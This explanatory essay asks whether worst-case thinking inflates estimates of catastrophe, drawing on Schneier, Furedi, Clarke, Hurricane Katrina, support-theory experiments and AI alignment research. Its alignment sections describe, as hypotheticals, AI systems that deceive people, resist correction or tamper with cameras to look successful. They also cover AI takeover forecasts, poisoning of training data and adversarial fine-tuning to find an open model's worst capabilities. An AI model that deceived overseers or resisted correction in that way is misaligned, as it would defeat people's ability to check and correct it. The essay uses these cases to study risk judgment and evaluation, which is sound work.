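# Does worst-case thinking distort judgments of how likely a catastrophe is?

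## The charge against worst-case thinking

Worst-case thinking is reasoning from the worst outcome one can imagine. Security specialists do it when they look for ways to break into a building or computer network, and civil engineers do it when they decide how high to build a levee. Critics argue that people who spend their days picturing disasters come to treat what could happen as what will happen, and that their warnings should therefore be given less weight. The dispute matters to anyone deciding how seriously to take a warning of catastrophe, such as a flood or an artificial intelligence escaping human control.

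The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the charge in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), an essay for CNN. At a conference, a moderator had asked a panel of cybersecurity leaders for their nightmare scenarios, and they gave the usual answers: attacks on the power grid, communications and the financial system. Schneier told the audience later that day that his own nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmares. He defines worst-case thinking more narrowly than people ordinarily do, as imagining the worst possible outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty". His definition excludes a person who imagines the worst and then asks how likely it is.

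The essay appeared eleven days after a failed car bombing in Times Square, but the reasoning it criticized was older. In September 2002 the Bush administration argued for striking potential enemies early in its National Security Strategy. The greater the threat, the administration wrote in a passage quoted by PBS (2002), "the greater is the risk of inaction", even if nobody knew when or where the enemy would attack. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, read the strategy as the precautionary principle applied to war. That principle comes from environmental policy and holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act on a serious threat. The most extreme version of the idea is attributed to Dick Cheney, then vice president, in a report by the journalist Ron Suskind that Evans (2012) repeats in *Nightmare Scenario*. According to that report, Cheney said in November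 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda towards a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

### Schneier's four arguments

Schneier's first complaint is that every decision has drawbacks and benefits, but worst-case thinkers look only at the worst that could follow from one of the options. Nuclear power, one of his examples, supports the complaint fairly well. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission expected the accident to cause either no cancers or too few to detect. The United States nonetheless started almost no new reactors for thirty years, and Evans argues that the coal and oil plants that utilities built instead "surely caused far more harm", through dirty air and a warmer climate. He gives no figures, and he blames public fear alone when reactors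 were also becoming very expensive. Still, it is hard to doubt that the coal and oil plants did more harm. Stern and Wiener recommend the obvious remedy, which is to assess the "full portfolio of risks", including those that a precaution increases. For nuclear power, that means weighing the risk of a meltdown against the harm from coal and oil.

Schneier next argues about the burden of proof. Worst-case thinkers assume that whoever proposes an action must prove the nightmare impossible, which nobody can do for a reactor or an airliner. Iraq is the clearest case. The 2002 strategy, as Stern and Wiener describe it, required "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction or face possible attack. However many empty warehouses a government shows inspectors, it cannot rule out weapons in one it has not opened. Yet near the end of the same essay, Schneier writes that anyone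 who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. The two statements are consistent only if he objects to how much proof people demand, not to who must supply it. On that reading, a reactor's builder must show that the plant is worth its risks, and a government that wants to invade a country must justify the invasion, but neither has to prove that disaster is impossible. The rule is less helpful for the volcanic ash that closed European airspace a month before he wrote, because airlines and regulators could each claim to be defending the status quo.

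He then argues that worst-case thinking can support any position and its opposite. The reactor may melt down if it is built, but without it society may run short of power and collapse. An aircraft flying near the ash may crash, but if flights are grounded, organs will arrive too late for transplant patients. If Saddam Hussein stays in power, he may use nuclear weapons he may have, but after an invasion the Middle East may fall into violence. One reader of Schneier's blog version, *Worst-Case Thinking*, objected that this repeats the half-a-calculation argument. He was largely right, because each pair comes from filling in the missing half. But the pairs also show that filling it in with more worst cases may not produce a decision.

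But they prove less than Schneier wants. Both sides can have a bad outcome without the outcomes being equally bad. Another reader pointed out that the worst case for the ash was damage to whole fleets at once, not a single crash. The queue for repairs could then cut air transport, including organ deliveries, for months or years. If he was right about the engineering, the two worst cases were far from equal, and comparing them did favor one side. The comparison still wouldn't have shown how likely the fleet-wide damage was. On Iraq, the main question was likelihood, and the people who answered it confidently were wrong, since searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion.

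Schneier's last argument is that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with imagination and then act on what they have imagined. He quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, on "unknown unknowns" and on the absence of evidence not being evidence of absence. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, by Furedi, reports that Rumsfeld was answering a questioner at a February 2002 briefing who had asked whether he had any evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld's point about absence of evidence is sometimes correct. If nobody has looked for evidence, the lack of it should not change the estimate of how likely the threat is. If people have searched hard in the places where evidence ought to be, finding none should lower the estimate. Schneier is right that finding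 none cannot justify raising it.

Schneier's complaint that society has lost the ability to calculate probabilities is weaker, because for some events there was never much to calculate from. One reader of his blog cited the formulas banks had used to price mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. He thought the mathematics was fine but the distributions were invented, and that admitting ignorance would have been better. Another pointed to the oil well gushing in the Gulf of Mexico that week, which he said the industry had dismissed as unthinkable. Even the Cato Institute's *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), which attacks precautionary reasoning in American defense policy, concedes that cost-benefit analysis relies on information about the size and likelihood of harm that is often unavailable. Not knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't justify expecting it or giving it a low probability, though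 Schneier sometimes writes as though it justified a low probability.

### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, published two years before the CNN essay, Schneier (2008) praised the habit of looking for ways a system could be misused, which at first looks like the worst-case thinking he later attacked. He and a friend had opened an ant farm and found a card to mail to the manufacturer with an address where the ants should be sent. The friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He also saw a way to misuse SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

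The security mindset is the habit of looking at a system and asking how someone could make it fail. Schneier argues that engineers mostly think about how to make things work, so they miss weaknesses that an attacker would see at once. He thought this habit was harder to teach than any technical subject, and he admired Tadayoshi Kohno's attempt to teach it in a course at the University of Washington. One of Kohno's students had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Most customers would have been pleased, but she wondered whether she could have taken someone else's car.

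None of these stories contains a probability. Schneier never suggests that many people receive ants from their enemies. He grants that one can quibble with the student's analysis of the dealership, and he wonders about the firm's liability and insurance, but he treats these as matters of "domain expertise". For him, the important thing is to notice the weakness and question it, while judging how much it matters requires separate knowledge. He evidently saw no conflict between this habit and his contempt for its misuse, since his April 2008 newsletter carried the essay directly below a call for entries to his annual Movie-Plot Threat Contest, a joke competition in which readers invent barely plausible terrorist attacks.

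People may not be able to separate working out how something could go wrong from judging how likely it is. Someone who has just worked out how to steal a car may well leave the dealership thinking that car theft is common. Schneier offers no measurements to support this psychological claim. Neither does Evans, who extends the charge to parents afraid of child abductors and admits that he knows of no study that has tried to measure the psychological change he describes.

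### Furedi and Clarke on possibilistic thinking

Schneier's 2010 essay quotes Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, and uses the term "possibilistic thinking", which Furedi had written about at length the year before. It means reasoning from what could happen instead of from how likely it is. In Furedi's account, people who think this way ask what can possibly go wrong, and their answer is always "everything". They then start treating the possible as the probable. He attributes this to a broad loss of faith in knowledge, which he finds among both environmentalists and the Bush administration. Once people believe that the future is unknowable, they give evidence little weight and accept the most frightening story.

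Furedi's main example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their programs stored years as two digits. A Wall Street economist warned of famine in the United States, and a Pentagon consultant would not rule out social collapse on the scale of Rwanda or Bosnia. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. Furedi concludes that the warnings and spending mainly turned a technical problem into an apocalyptic one.

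Furedi's Y2K example is weaker than he makes it sound. Programmers spent the late 1990s repairing the code, and New Year's Day would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed. Furedi does not try to determine which was true. He argues persuasively that the talk of famine had little basis, but much less persuasively that the repairs were a waste. He also opens with two warnings from late 2008, which he attributes to the same precautionary logic. A British commission warned that a serious disease outbreak or a bioterrorist incident in the next eighteen months could tip the world economy into depression, and an American panel called a biological attack likely by 2013. The American forecast was wrong. The British warning had the wrong date, but a pandemic did shut down much of the world economy in 2020, so the scenario was hardly the Hollywood fantasy he took it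 for.

Furedi's chief opponent in the article is Lee Clarke, a sociologist of disasters at Rutgers University. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) argues that people need probabilistic thinking but have focused so much on probabilities that they forget the possibilities. He told his publisher, the University of Chicago Press, that airline passengers know both that crashes are very rare and what happens if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, he argues for supplementing probability theory because large disasters are too few to yield a meaningful distribution. He adds that the supplement should stress consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood".

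Clarke also admits that the approach costs money. Interviewed by Howard for *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse* (2005), he imagined officials emptying New Orleans days before Hurricane Katrina, only for the storm to turn and head back to Tampa. This position is moderate, and most of Furedi's attack does not apply to it. But Clarke does not always keep to it. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* quotes him as saying that terrorists will detonate a nuclear device and that the only question is when. This is a forecast with no date or number, and it makes the slide from "can" to "will" that Furedi describes.

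Scholars continue to debate this. In climate science, Katzav still defends possibilistic ways of representing uncertainty, answering a recent challenge from the philosopher Corey Dethier in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) is closer to Clarke's position. Derbyshire ran a controlled experiment on a planning method that prompts people to consider surprising extremes, and offers the method as a complement to ordinary risk analysis.

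### A flood in numbers

Clarke's best evidence is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. In *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), he quotes Lieutenant General Carl Strock of the Army Corps of Engineers, who said that the city's defenses had prepared it for "a probable scenario, not the worst-case scenario". Strock said the Corps had been 99.5% assured that things would be all right, and then the other half a percent happened. Clarke takes this as a failure of probabilistic thinking. Some arithmetic suggests a different diagnosis, but it requires three terms common in arguments about warnings.

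Strock's half a percent is a judged probability, the number a person gives for how likely something is, rather than a measured frequency. He did not say what period it covered, so suppose it is the chance of a disastrous flood in any one year. Calibration is how closely such numbers match how often the events occur. If well-calibrated engineers gave a figure of 0.5% for each of a thousand separate years of levee service, we would expect about five floods. Twenty floods would be strong evidence that their figures were too low. A single flood in a single city is very weak evidence either way, so Katrina alone cannot show that the Corps' estimate was bad.

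The third term is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Clarke had seen a figure of $150 billion for Katrina's damage, which he called a guess, and which covers more than one city. As a round number it will do:

0.005 × $150 billion = $750 million a year.

Leaving the deaths aside, levees that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to $750 million a year. In his interview with Howard, Clarke describes probabilism as the view that if the chance of something is really low, you don't need to worry about it very much. People do reason like that, and perhaps officials in Louisiana and Washington did. But anyone who multiplies the chance by the damage has good reason to worry about a flood with a half-percent chance. Clarke is criticizing people who consider probability but ignore consequences, and Schneier criticizes the opposite mistake.

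### Three things the charge could mean

Schneier runs together at least three complaints, and a defense against one of them may be no defense against the others.

The complaint could be that worst-case thinking makes people overestimate the chance of a catastrophe. He writes that it gives the rare "much more credence than it deserves". In July 2004 emergency officials rehearsed a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, whose surge came over the levees around New Orleans. An engineer might put the annual chance of a flood at 0.5% before such an exercise and at 5% after it, which would raise her expected loss tenfold, to $7.5 billion a year. She may be right to revise her estimate if the rehearsal exposed a weak levee, but she has made a mistake if it only gave her a vivid picture of the water. Researchers can look for such mistakes by comparing people's estimates before and after they imagine a disaster,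 or by checking the estimates against a record where one exists.

The complaint could instead be that worst-case thinking leaves probability out of the decision. Schneier's definition fits this complaint, since it refers to acting as if the outcome were certain. The engineer would still tell a colleague that the chance is 0.5%, but she would spend anything up to the full $150 billion, as if the flood were sure to come this year. Cheney's reported remark is a very clear example. He gave no estimate of his own, but said that a 1% chance was large enough to treat as a certainty and added that the matter was "not about our analysis". Under that rule, the government would respond the same way whether analysts put the chance at 1% or 50%. To detect this fault, one has to ask whether a probability ten times smaller would have changed the decision.

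Someone may also have mistaken a design requirement for a forecast. A design requirement is a condition that a system must meet in bad circumstances. Suppose New Orleans orders levees that can hold against a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class. The order is compatible with any view of how often such storms arrive, so a resident who concludes that the engineers expect one soon has misread it. Schneier lists "bad systems design" among the results of worst-case thinking, and a requirement can be a bad one. A reader of his blog gave the example of requiring every structure in the United States to withstand the most violent earthquake anyone can imagine, which would make building prohibitively expensive in most of the country. That objection is to the cost of the standard, and it doesn't depend on whether whoever wrote the rule expects such an earthquake.

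## Decide what the worst case is being used for

Before asking whether a worst case is likely, a reader has to find out what its author is using it for, because a levee standard and a flood forecast can describe the same storm in the same words. If it is a forecast, the author thinks it has a substantial chance of happening. It may instead be a design requirement, such as an order for levees that hold against a Category 5 hurricane. Some authors use the worst case as an upper bound, a level of harm they expect nothing to exceed. Others use it to choose what to work on, because they think working on an unlikely bad case will do more good than working on a likely mild one. "That's far-fetched" is a serious objection to a forecast but is often irrelevant to the other uses, though less often than people who work on worst cases tend to assume.

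Most of these distinctions come from Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. Shlegeris, who works on alignment, thought that researchers kept confusing several reasons for assuming the worst. Some are reasons to think a bad outcome is more likely. An adversary may be searching for the failure, most of the possible outcomes may be bad, or people may be too optimistic about their plans (the planning fallacy). The other reasons can apply even when the bad outcome is unlikely. A designer may want a solution that works in every situation, a researcher may think that effort matters most in the bad cases, or a project may face so many small dangers that someone should go through them one at a time.

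Mary Phuong, who discussed the post with him, proposed reducing the list to two questions: when should you believe that things will go badly, and when should you put your effort into the cases where they do? People can sensibly work on disasters they do not expect. A lifeguard, for example, watches for drownings all day and expects to see none.

For anyone judging a warning, the most useful part of Shlegeris's post is its replies to people who call a scenario implausible. An author who can't give any of these replies probably hasn't decided what the worst case is being used for. One reviewer complained that the post merely lists such replies, which is roughly true.

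A forecaster has the hardest reply to make. If she warns that a disaster is coming and someone calls it far-fetched, she has to say how likely it is, over what period, and why. The planning fallacy helps her only a little, and Shlegeris offers no reply based on it. If projects like the one she is forecasting usually go worse than planned, she should make her estimate more pessimistic by about the usual shortfall, which rarely takes it all the way to the worst case.

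### The cryptographer's eavesdropper

Shlegeris's best example of a design requirement comes from public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first meeting to agree on a key. Its inventors assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. A cryptographer can agree that this is unrealistically pessimistic and still assume it, because it keeps the problem simple and either result is useful. She either finds a method that also works in every less hostile situation, or learns that people who want privacy must keep eavesdroppers away from their messages by some other means.

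It is easy to see why a solution to the hard case covers the easier ones. Suppose an eavesdropper who reads all thousand of your messages learns nothing from them. Someone who reads only ten has less to go on. If she could learn a secret from her ten, so could anyone with the full thousand, by throwing away the other 990. The same reasoning works for anything a designer can score. Write f(d, x) for how well design d does in situation x, and p(x) for the probability of that situation. Then

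min f(d, x) ≤ Σ p(x) f(d, x),

where the left side is the design's worst score and the right side is its average. The inequality holds whatever the probabilities are, so a designer whose worst score is good enough doesn't need to estimate them. A good average gives no such assurance about the worst score. A system that works well for nearly everyone may still fail completely for the one person whose mail somebody is reading.

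But the guarantee covers only the situations on the designer's list. An eavesdropper who can alter messages as well as read them can break a simple public-key exchange by posing as each party to the other, and a proof of security against someone who only reads messages doesn't rule out this attack. The requirement may also be impossible to meet. For example, no prediction method does well on every possible data set, because for any method you can construct data on which it does badly.

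Shlegeris allows for this in his reply to the objection that the worst case is far-fetched. The designer agrees that the situation is surprisingly bad, but says that a solution to it would probably work however things turn out, and that nobody has yet convinced her that her assumptions make the problem impossible. The last point matters because if someone shows that the hard case has no solution, or only one that is too expensive to use, she has to ask how likely the milder cases are.

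AI researchers often make assumptions of this sort, which outsiders can easily misread. Some develop training methods on the assumption that they will have no interpretability tools (tools for working out what a neural network is computing). They want a method that doesn't depend on such tools, even though they don't believe they will lack them. Similarly, Shlegeris explains, much of the work on alignment methods that could survive commercial competition assumes no useful global coordination on AI, though few of the people doing it expect none.

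A worst case made for planning can easily be mistaken for a forecast, as happened in Britain during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In July the government's worst case was 65,000 deaths. By 18 March 2010 the country had counted 457, according to a timeline that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released. The July figure was about 140 times too high as a forecast, but it may have been sensible for planning, since nobody yet knew how severe the virus would be. British planners later wrote, in another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that such "reasonable worst case" figures are not predictions and leave out the possible benefits of antiviral drugs, antibiotics and modern hospital care. They conceded that people had not understood the word "reasonable". The microbiologist Hugh Pennington, in *The Swine Flu Review*, writes that the planning assumptions "reached the public labelled as predictions",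 though he adds that there was no panic.

### A ceiling for a released model

A worst case can also serve as an upper bound, a use missing from Shlegeris's list. OpenAI used one this way in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the company cannot recall it, so tests of the model as released reveal little about what somebody could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated how dangerous the model could become in biology and cybersecurity by taking the role of a skilled person with at least a million dollars' worth of computing who was trying to make it dangerous.

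OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model that it had judged to fall short of "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model generally scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests and about the same as o3 on tests with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the model did not reach High capability in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

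If the worst that anyone could do with a model falls below the line, so does everything else, and nobody needs to estimate how many people will try. A result above the line would have been much harder to use, because it would have shown that serious misuse was possible but not how probable it was. OpenAI would then have had to estimate how many people had both the skill and the wish to do it, or decide that the possibility alone was reason enough not to release the model.

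The other difficulty is that this upper bound may not be one. Wallace and colleagues measured the most dangerous version they managed to produce, and the most dangerous version anyone could produce is at least as bad:

worst found ≤ worst possible.

The conclusion is safe only if the true worst case, like the worst case found, falls below the threshold. OpenAI admits that it may have underestimated the worst case because it lacked more data and better tools. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methodology under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The review did not cover anyone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result for others to use.

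OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. The study is decent evidence that gpt-oss was not very dangerous by the standards of 2025, but weaker evidence that nobody could have made it very dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, and found that it added at most a little to what was already available in biology. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added, because they had not altered the rivals in the same way. But as Wallace and colleagues warn, each model in a long series could pass this test by being only slightly more capable than the one before, and the last may be very dangerous. They say developers should consider the absolute risk too.

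According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), assessors of open-weight models now have to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for worst-case assessment, but concedes that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A worst-case estimate is meant to set an upper limit on the harm anyone could do, so it is not undermined if hardly anybody would go to as much trouble as the assessors did. A stronger objection is that somebody could go to even more trouble and exceed the estimate.

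### Where effort counts most

Nobody knows how hard it will be to keep powerful AI systems under control. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between how much progress researchers have made (a) and how hard the problem is (h):

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − h)).

The slope of the curve, p(1 − p), is how much a little more progress raises p, the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Work that would raise a 50% chance of success to 52.5% would raise a 1% chance only to about 1.1%.

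Now take a researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, with success 99% likely, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with success only 50% likely. Her forecast of catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%.

To decide where to work, she multiplies each slope by the chance of that case:

easy: 0.9 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.009

hard: 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

Her effort does nearly three times as much good in the hard case, so she should work on that case, and doing so is consistent with not expecting it to happen. A visitor who saw her reading and writing about catastrophe all day might well guess that her forecast was much higher than 6%.

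If someone calls the hard case far-fetched, she can reply that it is where she can make the most difference. Unlike the cryptographer, she still has to consider probability. If she gave the hard case less than about a 4% chance, she would do more good by working on the easy one. The argument also assumes that a month's work moves researchers equally far along the curve in both cases, and it doesn't account for how many people are already working on each.

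By the same arithmetic, a pessimist who thinks failure is 99% likely should instead work on the possibility that the problem is easier than she expects, a point Shlegeris takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. But choosing to work on that possibility can make her forecast too optimistic. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* relays Yudkowsky's complaint about people who say that if some assumption is false we are doomed anyway, so we might as well assume it is true. Some of them go on to persuade themselves that the assumption was reasonable all along. Similarly, a researcher who works mostly from pessimistic assumptions could come to think catastrophe is more likely than it is.

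Shlegeris also thinks some unlikely dangers deserve work because there are so many of them. He doesn't consider it very likely that a terrorist will join the people labelling an AI system's training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. He would agree that any one of them probably won't happen, but would still want somebody to prevent it. That is reasonable for a single scenario. But if each of a hundred independent scenarios had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. Anyone who quotes that total is making a forecast and needs to give reasons for the 0.1%.

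### Christiano's method and his forecasts

Paul Christiano is a good test case for whether one person can keep a worst-case standard separate from a forecast. He helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2021 he described a research method that alternates between proposing a way to train an AI system and trying to think of a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he rejects the proposal.

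The story need not be likely. In one such story, people train a system to choose plans whose results look good on video, and it learns to tamper with the cameras. Christiano thought this sort of thing was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and he still rejected the proposal. He counted a story as plausible if it contradicted nothing he knew about the world. That is a low bar, but he did throw out the first version of another story because it required a computer to simulate, in full physical detail, a world that contained the computer.

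By then he had failure stories for several of the main approaches he had worked on, but he didn't think catastrophe was nearly certain, which he should have thought if the method had determined his beliefs. In an interview that December on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This is an expected loss, so it isn't quite a probability, but it already allowed for the chance that alignment would succeed, and he put the loss close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as possible.

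In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks the 46% into the 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction without a takeover, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano warned that the numbers were very rough, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

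These numbers are high but far from 100%, so at least one person has rejected every design with a plausible failure story without concluding that failure was certain. The method may still have raised his forecast. If Christiano would have said 5% without years of inventing failure stories, the habit more than quadrupled his estimate, and nobody could tell that from the 22% alone. We also can't infer much about other people from his case, because he invented the worst cases himself and had thought carefully about what they were for, whereas the British public in 2009 was mostly given just a number.

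In November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a more urgent forecast. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and be in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano – We could be 12 months away from AIs...*, he said the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed.

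The two statements are reasonably consistent, since a coin flip over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is spread evenly. They are harder to compare with the 2023 estimate of 22%, which had no three-year limit and allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. In the discussion that followed that estimate, he guessed about 50% if nobody made such efforts. The conditions are not identical, but the coin flip seems a smaller increase than it first appears, and the larger change is in how soon he expects the danger.

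Christiano had long expected AI to advance relatively gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, lists hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month among the things that changed Christiano's mind. He already had his worst-case method in 2021, when he sounded much less alarmed, so the method alone can't easily explain the change. Five more years of thinking about failures may still have affected how he read the news. If someone had called the camera story far-fetched, he could have replied that he only wanted a design that would survive it. Now that he is making a forecast, he has to answer that objection with evidence. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI is improving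 quickly, but much weaker evidence that the systems would try to take over.

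## List the failures, and check what listing does to the estimate

After deciding what a worst case is for, an author lists the ways the system could fail. Schneier's charge implies that writing this list makes disaster seem more likely to its writer. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1970s and have often found it true. But the effect depends on what is listed, and in some experiments people who listed more dangers became more optimistic.

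### Imagining an event

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman raised the problem in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974). People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If they have no examples to remember, they make some up and judge by how easily they can do that. In one test, Tversky and Kahneman asked how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. The answer is 45 for committees of two or eight, because every choice of two people leaves out a different eight. The median guesses were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight, which are harder to picture as distinct groups.

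They thought that people judge risks in the same way. Someone planning an expedition imagines difficulties the expedition couldn't cope with, and if she pictures many vividly, the trip will look extremely dangerous whether or not any of them is likely. They added that she may badly underestimate the risk if some of the dangers are hard to think of. Schneier bases his charge on the first half of this argument, and Clarke could fairly cite the second half in reply.

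The psychologist John Carroll published a more direct test in 1978. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then gave its imagined winner better chances than the other group did. Nobody had learned anything new about the election, so imagining the outcome must have moved the estimates. But these people already knew that either man could win, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone imagines a disaster she had never considered.

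### Support theory

Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on a theory of why the wording of a question changes the answer. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Someone who judges how likely a hypothesis H is, as against an alternative A, compares how strong the evidence for each one seems to her:

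P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Here s(H) is the support for H, which has no natural unit because only the ratio matters. Suppose a resident of New Orleans considers whether the city will flood this year. If "a flood" has a support of 1 in her mind and "no flood" has 19, her judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. An engineer then asks her how likely the city is to flood because water comes over the levees, a floodwall gives way, the pumps fail, or something else happens. "A flood" already included all of these, but she may have been thinking only of water coming over the levees. If the longer description has a support of 2, her answer rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%, even though the city's risk of flooding is the same.

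Describing an event by naming specific ways it could happen is called unpacking. In the original theory unpacking can raise support or leave it alone, but cannot lower it:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ).

Listing the ways an event could happen can raise people's estimates by reminding them of possibilities they had forgotten or by making familiar ones more prominent. Only the second is clearly a mistake. Rottenstreich and Tversky reported in 1997 that people thought a trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to end without a guilty verdict, though the two descriptions mean the same thing. Someone who had forgotten about hung juries was right to raise her estimate when the question reminded her of them. It is harder to excuse people who think "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" is a more likely cause of death than "homicide". Nobody needs reminding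 that killers are either strangers or not, although the longer wording may have brought particular kinds of murder to mind.

Conversely, naming ways the alternative could happen raises s(A) and lowers the judged probability of H, as Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed. If the engineer also described how the levees could hold, the storm could turn away and the pumps could keep up, and this doubled the support for "no flood" to 38, the resident's answer would return to 2/40, or 5%. A warning that names ten routes to disaster and none to safety is therefore likely to raise readers' estimates, even if every item is accurate.

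### Parts that add up to too much

Support theory also predicts that people's probability estimates for the separate parts of an event will usually sum to more than their estimate for the whole, a pattern called subadditivity. Trained professionals are prone to it too. In 1995, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues showed this with 52 physicians who read about a hospital patient. Each physician estimated the chance of one outcome: that the patient would die in hospital, go home but die within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, so the average estimates should have summed to about 100%, but they summed to 164%. The inconsistency appeared only across the group, because each physician gave a single estimate.

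Johnson and colleagues came closer to Schneier's subject in a 1993 insurance study. They asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. One group offered an average of $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism, and another offered $12.03 for one covering death from any cause. The second policy covers everything the first does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. Presumably "terrorism" brought a definite event to mind and "any cause" did not. The prices don't measure how likely people thought terrorism was, though. People may have thought it no more likely than other causes of death and still offered more because the idea horrified them, which would be probability neglect.

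Leaving a cause off a list also lowers people's estimate of it. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of causes, for a car that won't start. People who saw the full diagram, which named several causes such as a flat battery, attributed about 8% of failures to a branch for "all other problems". Others saw a version without some of the named causes. They should have moved those causes' share into "all other problems", raising it to about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

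In the fault-tree study, Fischhoff and his colleagues told everyone that a car would not start and asked only why. Nobody's estimate of the overall chance of failure could rise, so the study doesn't show that listing failures inflates the risk, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. It does show that people forget whatever the list leaves out. An analyst who estimates the chance of a disaster by adding up the causes on her list may put each listed cause too high and the unlisted ones much too low. The two errors partly cancel, and there is no general reason to expect either to be larger.

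### Tetlock's Canadian experts

The best evidence for the critics comes from experts who imagined political upheavals in their own field. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, tested a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and write a full story about how each could happen. Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible breakup of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarized the results for Econlib in 2006, soon after they appeared in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*.

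Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the various outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and their totals for Canada averaged 158%. Tetlock attributes this to a vague possibility turning into vivid stories. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each step seems plausible, and, in his words, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". But a three-step story has only a 12.5% chance of coming true if each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened.

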